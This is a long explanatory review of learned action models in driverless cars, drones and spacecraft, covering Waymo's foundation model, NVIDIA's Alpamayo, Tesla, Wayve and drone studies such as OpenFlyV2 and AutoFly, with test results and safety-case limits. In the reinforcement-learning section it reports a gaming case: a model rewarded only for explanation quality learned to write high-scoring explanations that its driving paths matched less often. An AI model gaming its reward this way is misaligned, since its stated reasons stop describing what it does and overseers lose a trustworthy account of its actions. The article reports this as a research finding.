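# Action models in autonomous vehicles, drones and spacecraft: uses, robustness and safety assurance

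## What is an action model, and what would it do in a vehicle?

An action model is a machine-learning model whose output a machine carries out. The output may be a plan, a path or a command to a motor. The input is sensor data, usually camera images, and often a goal in words or map coordinates. Engineers have tried such models in cars, small drones, a robot aboard the International Space Station and, indirectly, a rover on Mars. In the older approach to automating a vehicle, programmers specify how it should decide, as rules or as a search through possible routes. A learned model can pick up behaviour that nobody managed to write as rules, but nobody can extract the rules from the model either, which causes much of the difficulty of showing that such a vehicle is safe.

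The phrase also has an older meaning, which is still in use and causes some confusion. In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of steps from a starting situation to a goal, an action model describes what each action requires and what it changes. Amir and Chang (2014), in *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models*, use the term for "actions' preconditions and effects". A search program uses these descriptions to choose the actions, whereas an action model in the newer sense chooses them itself. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, give a drone example in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation, with the actions fly, take-photo and return-to-base. The precondition for flying from the base to a waypoint is that the drone is at the base. Afterwards it is at the waypoint (an "add effect") and no longer at the base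 (a "delete effect"). If the goal is to photograph two waypoints, say, the search program finds a sequence of actions that achieves it. Researchers still work on learning these descriptions from data, as in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026).

### The main kinds

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text from the web, and train it further on records of machines moving. For a car, the web training may supply associations, such as giving way to a siren, that driving records rarely contain. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a robot model that expressed movements as text tokens. It writes the model as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a probability distribution over the next several actions, Aₜ,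 given oₜ, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the machine's own state at time t. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several forms that actions can take for cars: points to reach at set times, a continuous profile of speed and curvature, direct values for steering, throttle and brake, and plain words such as "turn left".

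A reinforcement learning (RL) control policy is much smaller. Developers train it by trial and reward, usually in simulation, and then load it onto the machine. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a team at Delft University of Technology trained to fly a racing drone. The control network has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands to the motors 500 times a second, or about once every six centimetres at the drone's top speed of 100 km/h. The network does not use language, and its task was fixed in training. On 27 May 2025, in an experiment called APIARY, a US Naval Research Laboratory team ran a similar policy on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that moves around the space station on electric fans. The policy's inputs were the robot's velocities and its errors in position and orientation, and its outputs were a force and a torque (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues,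 2025).

Other systems plan with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, define it as a distribution p(yₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) over the next observation or state y, given the current observation o and a candidate action a. This is close to the old sense of "action model", and Zhang and colleagues note that some world models store preconditions and effects much as PDDL does. A world model only makes predictions, so a planner has to choose the action, for instance by using the model to predict the outcome of several manoeuvres and picking the one that scores best. A world-action model is a single network that learns both to predict the future and to act.

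Finally, a language model can write a plan that other software executes. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove a route of about 400 metres that Anthropic's model Claude had plotted, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. According to Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*, Claude used orbital images to plot the route in segments of roughly ten metres, revised the waypoints between them, and converted the result into the rover's command language. Claude ran on Earth and did not control the wheels directly. Huang and colleagues combine the two meanings of "action model" by having a language model write the PDDL descriptions for a drone and a classical planner work out the sequence of actions, which they tested in simulation.

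### One decision, two stacks

Suppose a car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane while a cyclist approaches from the other direction. The car can wait behind the van or go round it.

A conventional system handles this in four stages. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual algorithms for each. Perception software finds the van and the cyclist in the camera, radar and laser data and gives each a position and speed. Prediction software estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. The planner, perhaps a finite-state machine (a set of modes such as "follow lane" and "wait", with rules for switching between them), selects "wait" and produces a trajectory, a sequence of future positions and speeds. A controller turns the trajectory into braking and steering. If the car instead pulls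 out in front of the cyclist, an engineer can check each handover to find out whether the detector missed the cyclist, the predictor got the speed wrong or the planner accepted too small a gap. But every later stage takes the perception output as correct, so errors in it carry through, and engineers tune each module for its own target, which may not be good driving.

*EponaX* (2026), a planner from the driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, is an example of a learned action model. It takes in three recent sets of images from six cameras, along with the route ahead, lane guidance and the speed limit. The system converts each set into 1,163 tokens, which are lists of numbers, and a 28-layer network adapted from a language model processes them together. A trajectory generator then starts from random noise and refines it in five steps into 60 future positions and headings, covering six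 seconds. The system repeats this process ten times a second. At 50 km/h, each plan reaches about 83 metres ahead, and the car travels 1.4 metres before the next one.

The car doesn't have to produce a box around the van or a forecast for the cyclist, because three stages have become one. It still needs a controller to turn the trajectory into steering. Jiang and colleagues consider trajectories steadier and easier to interpret than raw steering commands. After a bad decision, the engineer has the images, the route and the trajectory, but must guess how the first two led to the third. During training, *EponaX* also predicted future images, depth and object classes, up to 20 seconds ahead, but the vehicle runs without those outputs to save computation. In road tests in Shanghai with a driver ready to take over, it covered about 240 km and needed three to five safety-related interventions per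 100 km, or about seven to twelve in all.

Some learned designs still keep the outputs of perception, prediction and planning, even though they train all three as a single network. Kadam and Parsa distinguish "dual-system" models, in which a slow vision-language model passes numerical features to a fast action module, from "hierarchical" ones, in which it passes a sentence or a drawn path. A person can read the sentence or path, but the features are no easier to read than any other layer of the network. Many VLAs also output reasoning text before they act, but that text may not explain the action.

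The learned part can also be at either end of the stack. On Astrobee, it replaced only the last step, the calculation of force and torque, and the rest of NASA's software was unchanged. On Mars, it replaced the human route planners at the top. Perseverance's own navigation software, ENav, builds terrain maps from stereo images and finds geometrically safe paths. It has driven the rover for most of its journey, according to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026). Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a vehicle "uses an action model" unless they also know which step the model has taken over.

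### Training and its limits

In imitation learning, developers record an expert, usually a human driver, and train the model to output what the expert did in the same situation. This is appealing because nobody has to define good driving. But when the model drifts, say half a metre towards the kerb, it has few recorded examples of how to get back, because human drivers seldom end up there. Its next output is then a little worse, and the errors compound. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) add in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that dangerous events are rare in ordinary driving data, so the model has the fewest examples to copy in the situations where mistakes do the most harm.

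In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by practice instead of from recordings. It tries actions, a formula gives each result a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This often takes millions of attempts, as Xu and colleagues note, and the early ones go badly, so training nearly always happens in a simulator. Xu and colleagues see imitation as a way to get a driving model started and RL as a way to refine it.

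The planning horizon is how far ahead a planner chooses its actions. It is six seconds for *EponaX* and a whole drive for the Mars route. The racing drone's network outputs only the next motor command, although the reward used to train it depended on what happened later.

Makers also specify a system's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions they built it for. The *EponaX* road tests included night driving, rain and stretches of highway on four Shanghai routes, so they don't show how the system would perform in snow or in Munich.

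Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. It can happen inside the ODD, and simulators often introduce it. Bahnam and colleagues found that their drone's simulated lap times closely matched its real ones, but its simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the drone's camera-based estimate of its position. This makes it harder to establish safety in simulation, since the crash rate is the more important measure for that purpose.

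When a machine cannot continue, it needs a safe state to fall back to, such as a stopped car or a landed drone. Astrobee needed one during its seven-minute test, when its position error passed a preset threshold on its first docking attempt. The software switched from the learned policy to NASA's ordinary controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

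A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "this taxi is safe enough in this district, below this speed", and breaks it into smaller claims that someone can test. The evidence may come from simulation, from supervised trials in which a person can step in, or from unsupervised operation, and these differ in what they can show. The Shanghai drives and the Astrobee flight were both supervised trials, so they don't show what would have happened with nobody there to take over.

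### What makes an objective complex

In practice, a vehicle's objective combines a goal with hard limits, legal and social rules, and trade-offs that nobody has fully written down. Zhang and colleagues define the driving task more simply, as moving a vehicle from A to B without a collision. A car that held up traffic by driving at walking pace would meet that definition.

- **A taxi trip.** The goal is to get a passenger to the hospital entrance. The car must not hit anyone, and it cannot brake harder than its tyres allow. It has to obey the signals, make way for ambulances and not stop across a bus bay. A bigger gap to the car in front is safer, until other drivers start cutting into it.
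- **A drone inspection.** The goal is a photograph of every insulator on a power line. PDDL can record "photo taken" as true or false; whether the picture is sharp enough to show a crack is harder to state. The drone must keep clear of the wires and save enough battery to return, and it must respect airspace limits and people's privacy. Flying closer gives better pictures and less room for a gust.
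- **A rover's science day.** The goal is to reach an outcrop and study it. Tilt, wheel slip and stored energy set the limits. International planetary-protection rules restrict where a rover may risk carrying microbes from Earth. Every hour of driving is an hour not spent on measurements.

RL requires safety, comfort, efficiency and legality to be combined into a single score, and Xu and colleagues warn that this biases what the model learns. Even for a race through eleven gates, the Delft team's reward had eight adjustable weights, including ones for progress and crashing. The team's more aggressive networks were faster but less reliable, so the team had to decide how much reliability to give up for speed.

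### The three settings compared

| | Car | Drone | Spacecraft or rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Tenths of a second to a few seconds | Milliseconds to stay stable, fractions of a second to avoid an obstacle | Minutes or hours for a rover between drives; seconds in docking or landing |
| Ability to stop | Good, though a car stopped in a live lane is itself a hazard | A multirotor can hover until the battery runs low; a fixed-wing drone cannot | A rover can stop and wait for Earth; a craft in orbit keeps moving |
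| Contact with people | Constant | Intermittent, mostly people below | None on Mars; close on a crewed station |
| Onboard computing | Enough to run a network of about two billion parameters ten times a second (*EponaX*) | Tight limits on weight and power; the racing drone carries a small graphics processor | Much slower; one satellite-repair craft has five 800 MHz boards (Chapin and colleagues) |
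| Who is exposed to harm | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers | People below, other aircraft | Mainly the mission and its budget; crew and other satellites in orbit |

The last column covers two very different situations. A rover on Mars cannot get help quickly, since a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, but it can usually stay still safely until help comes. A lander in its final descent cannot stop and wait, and it has to react about as fast as a car while using a spacecraft's computer.

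## How do driverless cars use action models?

Strictly speaking, a driverless car has nobody on board who is responsible for the driving. Engineers call this Level 4 when the car can drive this way only within a set operational design domain, such as one city in most weather. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the software may steer and brake for an hour without help, but a person has to watch the road and catch its mistakes. Companies put similar action models into both kinds of car, so readers can't tell from a description of a model whether it has driven with or without human supervision.

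### Waymo's planner

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver by August 2026. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the Waymo Foundation Model, the large network behind its cars. The model has three main parts.

The sensor-fusion encoder combines camera images, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) over time. It would output the stopped delivery van and the oncoming cyclist as labeled objects. It also outputs embeddings, long lists of numbers that can carry details no label covers.

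A driving vision-language model works alongside it, using the camera images to interpret rare scenes. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned it on driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is physically clear, so a purely geometric planner might drive through. The vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

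The world decoder takes the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, generates trajectories for the car, and outputs signals that help check those trajectories.

This puts Waymo's system between the conventional stack and a fully learned one like *EponaX*. During training, corrections flow back through the whole network, so the encoder learns whatever helps the final trajectory. But the network still produces explicit objects and road layouts while the car is driving, and Waymo uses them for onboard checks, simulation and scoring. After a mistake, an engineer can check whether the network listed a cyclist among the objects, for example, but that won't always explain the trajectory, because the decoder also uses the embeddings.

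Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, goes further, stating that vision-language models are "too slow for real-time control" and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. Waymo therefore leaves moment-to-moment control to the fast sensor-fusion path and uses the slower model for high-level hints, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a crash site. Waymo has more driving experience than almost anyone, but it published no delay or distance-error figures to support this judgement. Neither account gives the size of the models, how often the vision-language model runs, or how often its hints change what the car does.

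The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo first trains a large "teacher" and then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. The student, which drives the car, has the same overall structure as the teacher. A separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it, though engineers dispute the value of this kind of safeguard.

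### Waymo's simulator and critic

Waymo also builds a simulator and a critic from the same foundation model. The critic scores driving for safety, legality and comfort.

The newest version of Waymo's simulator is a learned world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can give it driving inputs, change the road layout and other traffic, or describe the weather in words. They have used it to generate a tornado, a lion, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road. They can also take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had gone first. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images do this badly because their images break up when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route.

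Training then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the driving model in the simulator by reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, the critic searches logs of driverless trips for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, and the driving model trains on those. Waymo tests the updated model in simulation and releases it only after a separate safety review. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage is now far larger.

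The outer loop addresses imitation learning's shortage of examples that show recovery from errors. A driverless fleet records the errors its own software makes, so the corrections cover situations that the model handles badly.

Waymo warns that without a good critic the driver would be "grading its own homework", but its driver, simulator and critic are all built on one foundation model and could share its flaws. If that model has never learned to recognise some object, the driver may miss it, the simulator may never generate it and the critic may not flag the mistake. Real driving still exposes such gaps, sometimes through a crash. Waymo hasn't given figures in these accounts for how often simulated outcomes match real ones, so outsiders can't tell how much safety checking can be left to the simulator.

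### NVIDIA's Alpamayo

NVIDIA makes chips and software for other companies' cars, and it has published far more about its planner than Waymo has. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes a short explanation and then produces a trajectory.

In the paper's experiments, the model took images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, plus the car's recent motion. It can also take text, such as a navigation instruction. It does not use lidar or radar. A 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens, which go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on questions about physical scenes.

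**Written reasoning.** The model next generates about 40 tokens of text explaining what the car should do and why. At an all-way stop, for example, its output was that the car had to yield because an SUV and a pickup truck were in the intersection. NVIDIA calls these explanations Chain of Causation, and trained the model on 700,000 video segments labelled with them. Earlier datasets had many useless explanations, such as advice to be cautious or reasons that mentioned the sunshine. Some cited events that hadn't happened yet, because the labeller had watched the whole clip. NVIDIA's labellers picked out possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, and only then watched the next six seconds to identify the decision from a fixed list. People wrote or checked about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 generated the rest.

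**Trajectory decoder.** A smaller network, the action expert, turns all this into 64 steps of 0.1 seconds each. At each step i it outputs an acceleration aᵢ and a curvature κᵢ (how sharply the path bends) rather than a position. Simple equations of motion convert these into a path. The speed becomes vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + aᵢΔT, and the heading turns by roughly κᵢvᵢΔT, where ΔT is 0.1 seconds. A car going at 5 metres per second, braking at 1 m/s² on a curve of 20 metres' radius, would slow to 4.9 metres per second in one step and turn by about 1.4 degrees. NVIDIA found that training on raw positions made the model sensitive to sensor noise. A path built from accelerations and curvatures also can't jump sideways, as a list of positions could.

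The action expert uses flow matching. In training, NVIDIA mixes a recorded control sequence a with random noise ε, and the network learns to predict the difference a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real driving. On the road, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions in five or ten steps. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from KE:SAI, a research group with a rival model, explains why this works better than predicting a single best path. If half of the recorded drivers went left at a fork and half went right, a network that minimises its average error learns to drive down the middle. Flow matching lets the network learn both routes and choose one.

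Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation processor, and 70 of those milliseconds went to writing the explanation. The same design without an explanation needed 29 milliseconds, and one that wrote out the trajectory token by token needed 312. NVIDIA's engineers therefore faced the same limit that Waymo describes, and they too used something faster than a language model for the last step. Unlike Waymo's system, Alpamayo-R1 waits for the written reasoning before every plan.

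#### What the tests found

NVIDIA first tested the model in open loop, by comparing its output with what a human driver did next. The model produces six trajectories, and its score, called minADE₆, is the average distance between the human's path and the closest of the six. On difficult scenes, over six seconds, a version that wrote explanations scored 0.868 metres, 12% better than the 0.994 metres scored by a version that only produced trajectories. On more ordinary scenes, the gain was about 5%.

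Scoring only the best of six trajectories, picked after the event, is a lenient test because a car can follow only one. When NVIDIA scored only the most likely trajectory of a similar model, the average error was about two metres.

The closed-loop test used NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, in which the model's trajectories move the car and change the next camera images. It covered 75 difficult 20-second scenes.

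| | Trajectory only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Drove off the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Same, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The reduction in driving off the road appears real, but the reduction in close encounters is well within the margin of error. NVIDIA reports it as 25%, which amounts to about one scene in 75, and the two versions perform equally when encounters that weren't the car's fault are excluded. The simulation was also closed-loop only for the car, because other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever it did. A model that cut in on another driver therefore couldn't learn how that driver would react.

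NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle in city traffic and reports that it needed no human intervention. The paper doesn't give the distance driven, so these drives show that the model can run in a car but don't measure how safely it drives.

#### Later versions

NVIDIA renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and has replaced it several times since. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 have about 10 billion parameters, and Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion. NVIDIA released the weights for 2 Super on 4 August 2026, having trained it on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, up from 80,000. The model can take input from up to seven cameras, so it can cover the area behind the car.

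2 Super is larger than version 1.5 but performed only slightly better in driving tests. On difficult recorded scenes, its error was 0.911 metres, against 0.916 for version 1.5. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA measured a score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for version 1.5, and those ranges overlap. The larger gain came between version 1, which scored 0.73, and version 1.5. On a test of reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, 2 Super scored 0.433 and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502.

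NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher model that carmakers can distil into smaller models, much as Waymo does internally. It isn't meant to drive a car itself, and it needs about 72 gigabytes of graphics memory with seven cameras running.

On 10 November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, the version that runs in the car itself. It has two billion parameters and writes an explanation only when the situation requires one. On DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for cars, it turns camera images into a trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. This is usable but slower than the 99 milliseconds in the first paper, because the hardware in a car is less powerful than a workstation.

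### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Post-training is any refinement after imitation that uses something other than the original recordings of human drivers. One reason for it is that imitation handles drift and rare events badly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Imitation gives the same score to two trajectories that are equally far from the human's path, even if one is smooth and the other brakes hard and then accelerates.

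Developers can supply the missing information in several ways. A stronger model can label situations that the student model's own driving led to, including bad ones. People or programs can compare pairs of trajectories and mark the better one; some researchers build these pairs from moments when a safety driver took over. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate scorer pick the best of several proposed trajectories while the car is driving.

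Alpamayo-R1 instead uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model produces several outputs for the same scene, and each gets a reward rᵢ. An output's advantage is Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where r̄ is the group's average reward. Suppose four plans for passing the delivery van score 2, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3, so training makes the plan that scored 4 more likely and the plan that scored 2 less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model keeps this training from erasing the driving skills learned by imitation.

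NVIDIA combined three rewards. A large reasoning model graded the explanation from 0 to 5. A simple program gave 1 if the trajectory did what the explanation described and 0 if it didn't. The third reward penalized collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human's trajectory. NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time when training a small model with half a billion parameters, so the effect of each is visible.

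| Training | Path error | Explanation grade | Path matches explanation | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reward for matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safe motion | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanation, the explanations got much better, but the car's path matched them less often. The model was learning to write explanations that scored well. Rewarding the match between explanation and path fixed this, although a match doesn't prove that the explanation caused the action. Close encounters fell by nearly half, but mainly after NVIDIA added safe motion to the reward. The model improved at what was rewarded, and anything left out of the reward could get worse without anyone noticing. These results come from NVIDIA's dataset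 of recorded scenes, not from the closed-loop simulator.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Edge in closed loop using AlpaGym, a system that runs the model inside the AlpaSim simulator, carries out its actions and rewards it based on the results. Other road users in AlpaGym react, unlike the replayed traffic in the first paper. NVIDIA reports that this training improved closed-loop driving performance by 48.9% over the best version without it, a large gain for a model of fixed size. However, because AlpaGym is built on AlpaSim, part of a gain like this can come from the model adapting to the simulator's quirks, and only driving on real roads would show how much.

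A good driving score may also be possible without a large model, written reasoning or reinforcement learning, despite what NVIDIA's results suggest. On 2 November 2026, KE:SAI released a planner that scored higher in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. It has 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1. Its only inputs are the front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the route. It writes no explanations, and KE:SAI trained it purely by imitation on about 1,800 hours of public data, in under a day on one eight-processor machine.

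KE:SAI attributes much of this to preventing shortcuts. A planner that is given its current speed can predict most recorded driving by keeping to that speed, but it then brakes too late when the car in front slows down. A planner that receives points along its route can steer towards them without using its images of the road, even when a point lies off the road. So KE:SAI first trained the network to interpret images, then added the speed in a second stage and the route points in a third, where it hid each point 91% of the time.

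This comparison also calls for some caution, because the small planner's training data included about seven hours of scenes made for AlpaSim, which gave it some experience of how that simulator looks. But the comparison does weaken the case that good driving comes from written reasoning. Written reasoning may still be useful in the rare scenes that make up little of any benchmark, and Waymo uses its language model for such scenes.

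### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla and Wayve have both chosen a single network that turns sensor data into vehicle motion. Both have disclosed less about the planners in their cars than NVIDIA has about Alpamayo.

Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, describe a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, outlined the design at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. The network takes in camera video, sound, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs steering and acceleration. It can also produce a 3D picture of its surroundings or a description in words, which helps engineers find faults. Tesla also uses a learned simulator. It hasn't published the network's structure, the rewards it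 trains on or test results that outsiders could reproduce.

The version that Tesla sells to car owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system, and the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla's separate robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 Tesla started running some of the cars without the employee. Owners' miles are supervised, so they have the same limit as evidence as the Shanghai drives of *EponaX*.

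Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the attempt to improve a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs the driver. It maintains that a system matures only through miles driven without a human driver. This opinion isn't neutral, because Waymo competes with Tesla and built its business on driverless cars rather than driver assistance. Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, which Tesla does not.

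Wayve, a London company, develops driving software for carmakers. In 2024 it presented LINGO-2, a vision-language-action model that drove on public roads while describing its decisions in words. Its GAIA world models generate driving video for training and testing. Wayve has been less open about its products, and this research does not show which parts are used in the software it sells. Nissan plans to use that software from its 2027 financial year for driver assistance, which a human driver would supervise. Wayve and Uber have also announced trials of Level 4 cars in London.

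### The services on the road

At the start of 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It reported well over 100 million driverless miles in December 2025 and more than 200 million eight months later. Amazon's Zoox was offering rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go ran driverless cars in Wuhan and several other cities, and Pony.ai did so in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide had begun driverless service in Abu Dhabi.

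Far less is public about the planners in most of these cars. Waymo's planner is known only in outline, without the numbers. A Waymo trip also depends on the validation layer, the maps, the extra sensors and the company's decisions about where and when to operate. Waymo's safety record therefore reflects the whole service and can't show how safe the learned planner would be on its own. It is even weaker evidence about a camera-only model such as Alpamayo, for which published results still come only from simulation and a few road tests.

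## What can action models do on drones?

There is less evidence about action models on drones than on robotaxis, and it comes mostly from simulations, races and several hundred flights with a person watching. One reason is that large models are hard to run on a drone, which has to lift its own computer and power it from the battery that keeps it in the air. A quadrotor is also unstable, and it stays level only because a flight controller corrects its motors hundreds of times a second, which is far too fast for a large model.

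A drone in trouble can't pull over as a car can. Hovering drains the battery about as fast as slow flight, and the drone drifts if it loses track of its position. Developers can save weight by keeping the model on the ground and exchanging images and commands by radio, but if the link drops, the drone loses its planner and has to hover, land or fly home using simpler software.

In most designs, therefore, the flight controller keeps the drone level while the action model supplies the next few positions or speeds, perhaps ten times a second.

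### OpenFlyV2

*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model small enough to run on the drone itself. It has a vision-language backbone of 0.8 billion parameters and an action expert of 0.2 billion. NVIDIA's Alpamayo has the same two-part design but is about ten times bigger. OpenFlyV2 runs on a Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. None of the four models it was compared with would fit on that computer.

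An operator might tell the drone to fly to a grey circular tower, turn left and continue to a white building. The backbone takes in that instruction, the current camera image, the drone's state and a summary of the flight so far. The action expert then outputs 12 waypoints, each a small movement relative to the drone, and a signal for when to stop. A path tracker converts the waypoints into speeds and turn rates, which the drone's ordinary flight controller carries out. The model produces a new set of waypoints ten times a second, computing each set while the drone flies the previous one so that the drone doesn't have to wait.

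Two shortcuts make this fast enough. The first is the flight summary. The software starts a new "event" whenever the drone's motion changes sharply, and keeps only the movement and the pictures from the start and end of each event. This cut the model's input from 446 tokens to at most 218, and the action expert's running time from 80 milliseconds to 20.

The second shortcut gives flow matching a better starting point than the pure noise that Alpamayo uses. Liu and colleagues sorted their training flights into four typical shapes. For each plan, a small network picks one shape, stretches and bends it to suit the situation, and adds a little noise. The action expert then predicts v, the difference between this rough draft z and a good path, and the drone flies z − v. One step is enough because the draft is already close. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 53.5% to 57.1%. With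 two steps, the version without the four shapes did at least as well (59.5% against 57.7%), so the shortcut helps mainly when computing time is limited.

The model's training data came from a collection of about 72,000 simulated flights and 60,000 questions and answers about aerial views, with no real flights. The team reconstructed some of the virtual sites from images of real campuses and disaster ruins. GPT-5 wrote the instructions, questions and answers, and human reviewers rejected 40% of them. The model learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which compared groups of four flights from the same starting point. NVIDIA used a similar method for Alpamayo-R1.

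#### The 300 real flights

Liu and colleagues then put the model on a DJI M30T quadrotor and flew it 300 times at ten sites, including campuses, factories, parks and city streets. Half the instructions named one landmark and half named two. The drone succeeded in 160 flights, or 53% (95% confidence interval 48% to 59%). It succeeded in 55% of flights at the eight sites absent from the training data and 49% at the two familiar ones, so the model had not simply memorised places.

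The real flights and the simulation defined success differently, so the real success rate isn't directly comparable with the similar rate of 51% in unfamiliar simulated places. In simulation, the drone had to finish within 25 metres of its goal without a collision. In the real flights, an observer judged whether it had followed the route and finished with the landmark near the middle or lower middle of the picture. The observer also ended any flight that clearly went the wrong way, so nobody knows where those flights would have finished. For safety, the drone held a constant altitude throughout.

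Most of the 140 failures had one of two causes. In some flights, the model picked the wrong landmark, which probably explains why the success rate was lower on campuses, where the buildings look alike, than elsewhere (46% versus 56%). In others, the drone turned too far and left the route. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model plans such short stretches that it cannot detect a heading error building up.

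Obstacle avoidance would not have prevented either kind of failure, because a drone's flight controller can work perfectly while the drone flies to the wrong building. Liu and colleagues propose that the model should confirm the landmark before committing to a route and be trained to recover from its own mistakes.

### AutoFly, UAV-Flow++ and WorldFly

*AutoFly* (Sun, Si and colleagues, 2026) keeps a much larger model on the ground. The model is built around a seven-billion-parameter language model and runs on a desktop graphics card, exchanging images and commands with the drone over Wi-Fi. It takes short instructions, such as to avoid the stacked obstacles and reach the red sports car, and outputs forward speed, vertical speed and turn rate. A second network estimates the distance to everything in the picture, so the drone needs only an ordinary colour camera.

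To get enough flights to copy, Sun and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent in each simulated scene until it reached its target 95% of the time. AutoFly learned from recordings of those agents and of human pilots, including about 1,000 real flights. The drones in the recordings spent 73% of the time dodging obstacles and 27% approaching the target. AutoFly succeeded in 17% of simulated tests when trained on the recordings as they were, and in 48% after the researchers rebalanced dodging and approaching. The distance-estimating network, the paper's main invention, added about four percentage points.

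In real flights, AutoFly reached the target 60% of the time indoors and 55% of the time among trees, a higher success rate than in simulation. It also collided more often, in 30% of indoor flights and 35% of flights among trees, compared with 22% in simulation. More simulated training did not always reduce collisions. When trained on real recordings alone, the drone succeeded in 10% of indoor flights and collided in 40%. Adding 5,000 simulated flights raised successes to 25% but also raised collisions to 65%. With 10,000 simulated flights, collisions fell to 30%.

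*UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a drone study from Beihang University, focuses on short manoeuvres, such as passing a tree on its left or landing beside an object. Its model, FlowVLA, outputs the drone's next ten positions and headings, covering two seconds. Training on about 9,800 real flights by expert pilots and 10,100 simulated ones gave it a 75.6% success rate in simulation. Reinforcement learning on four of the manoeuvres then raised this to 93.2%.

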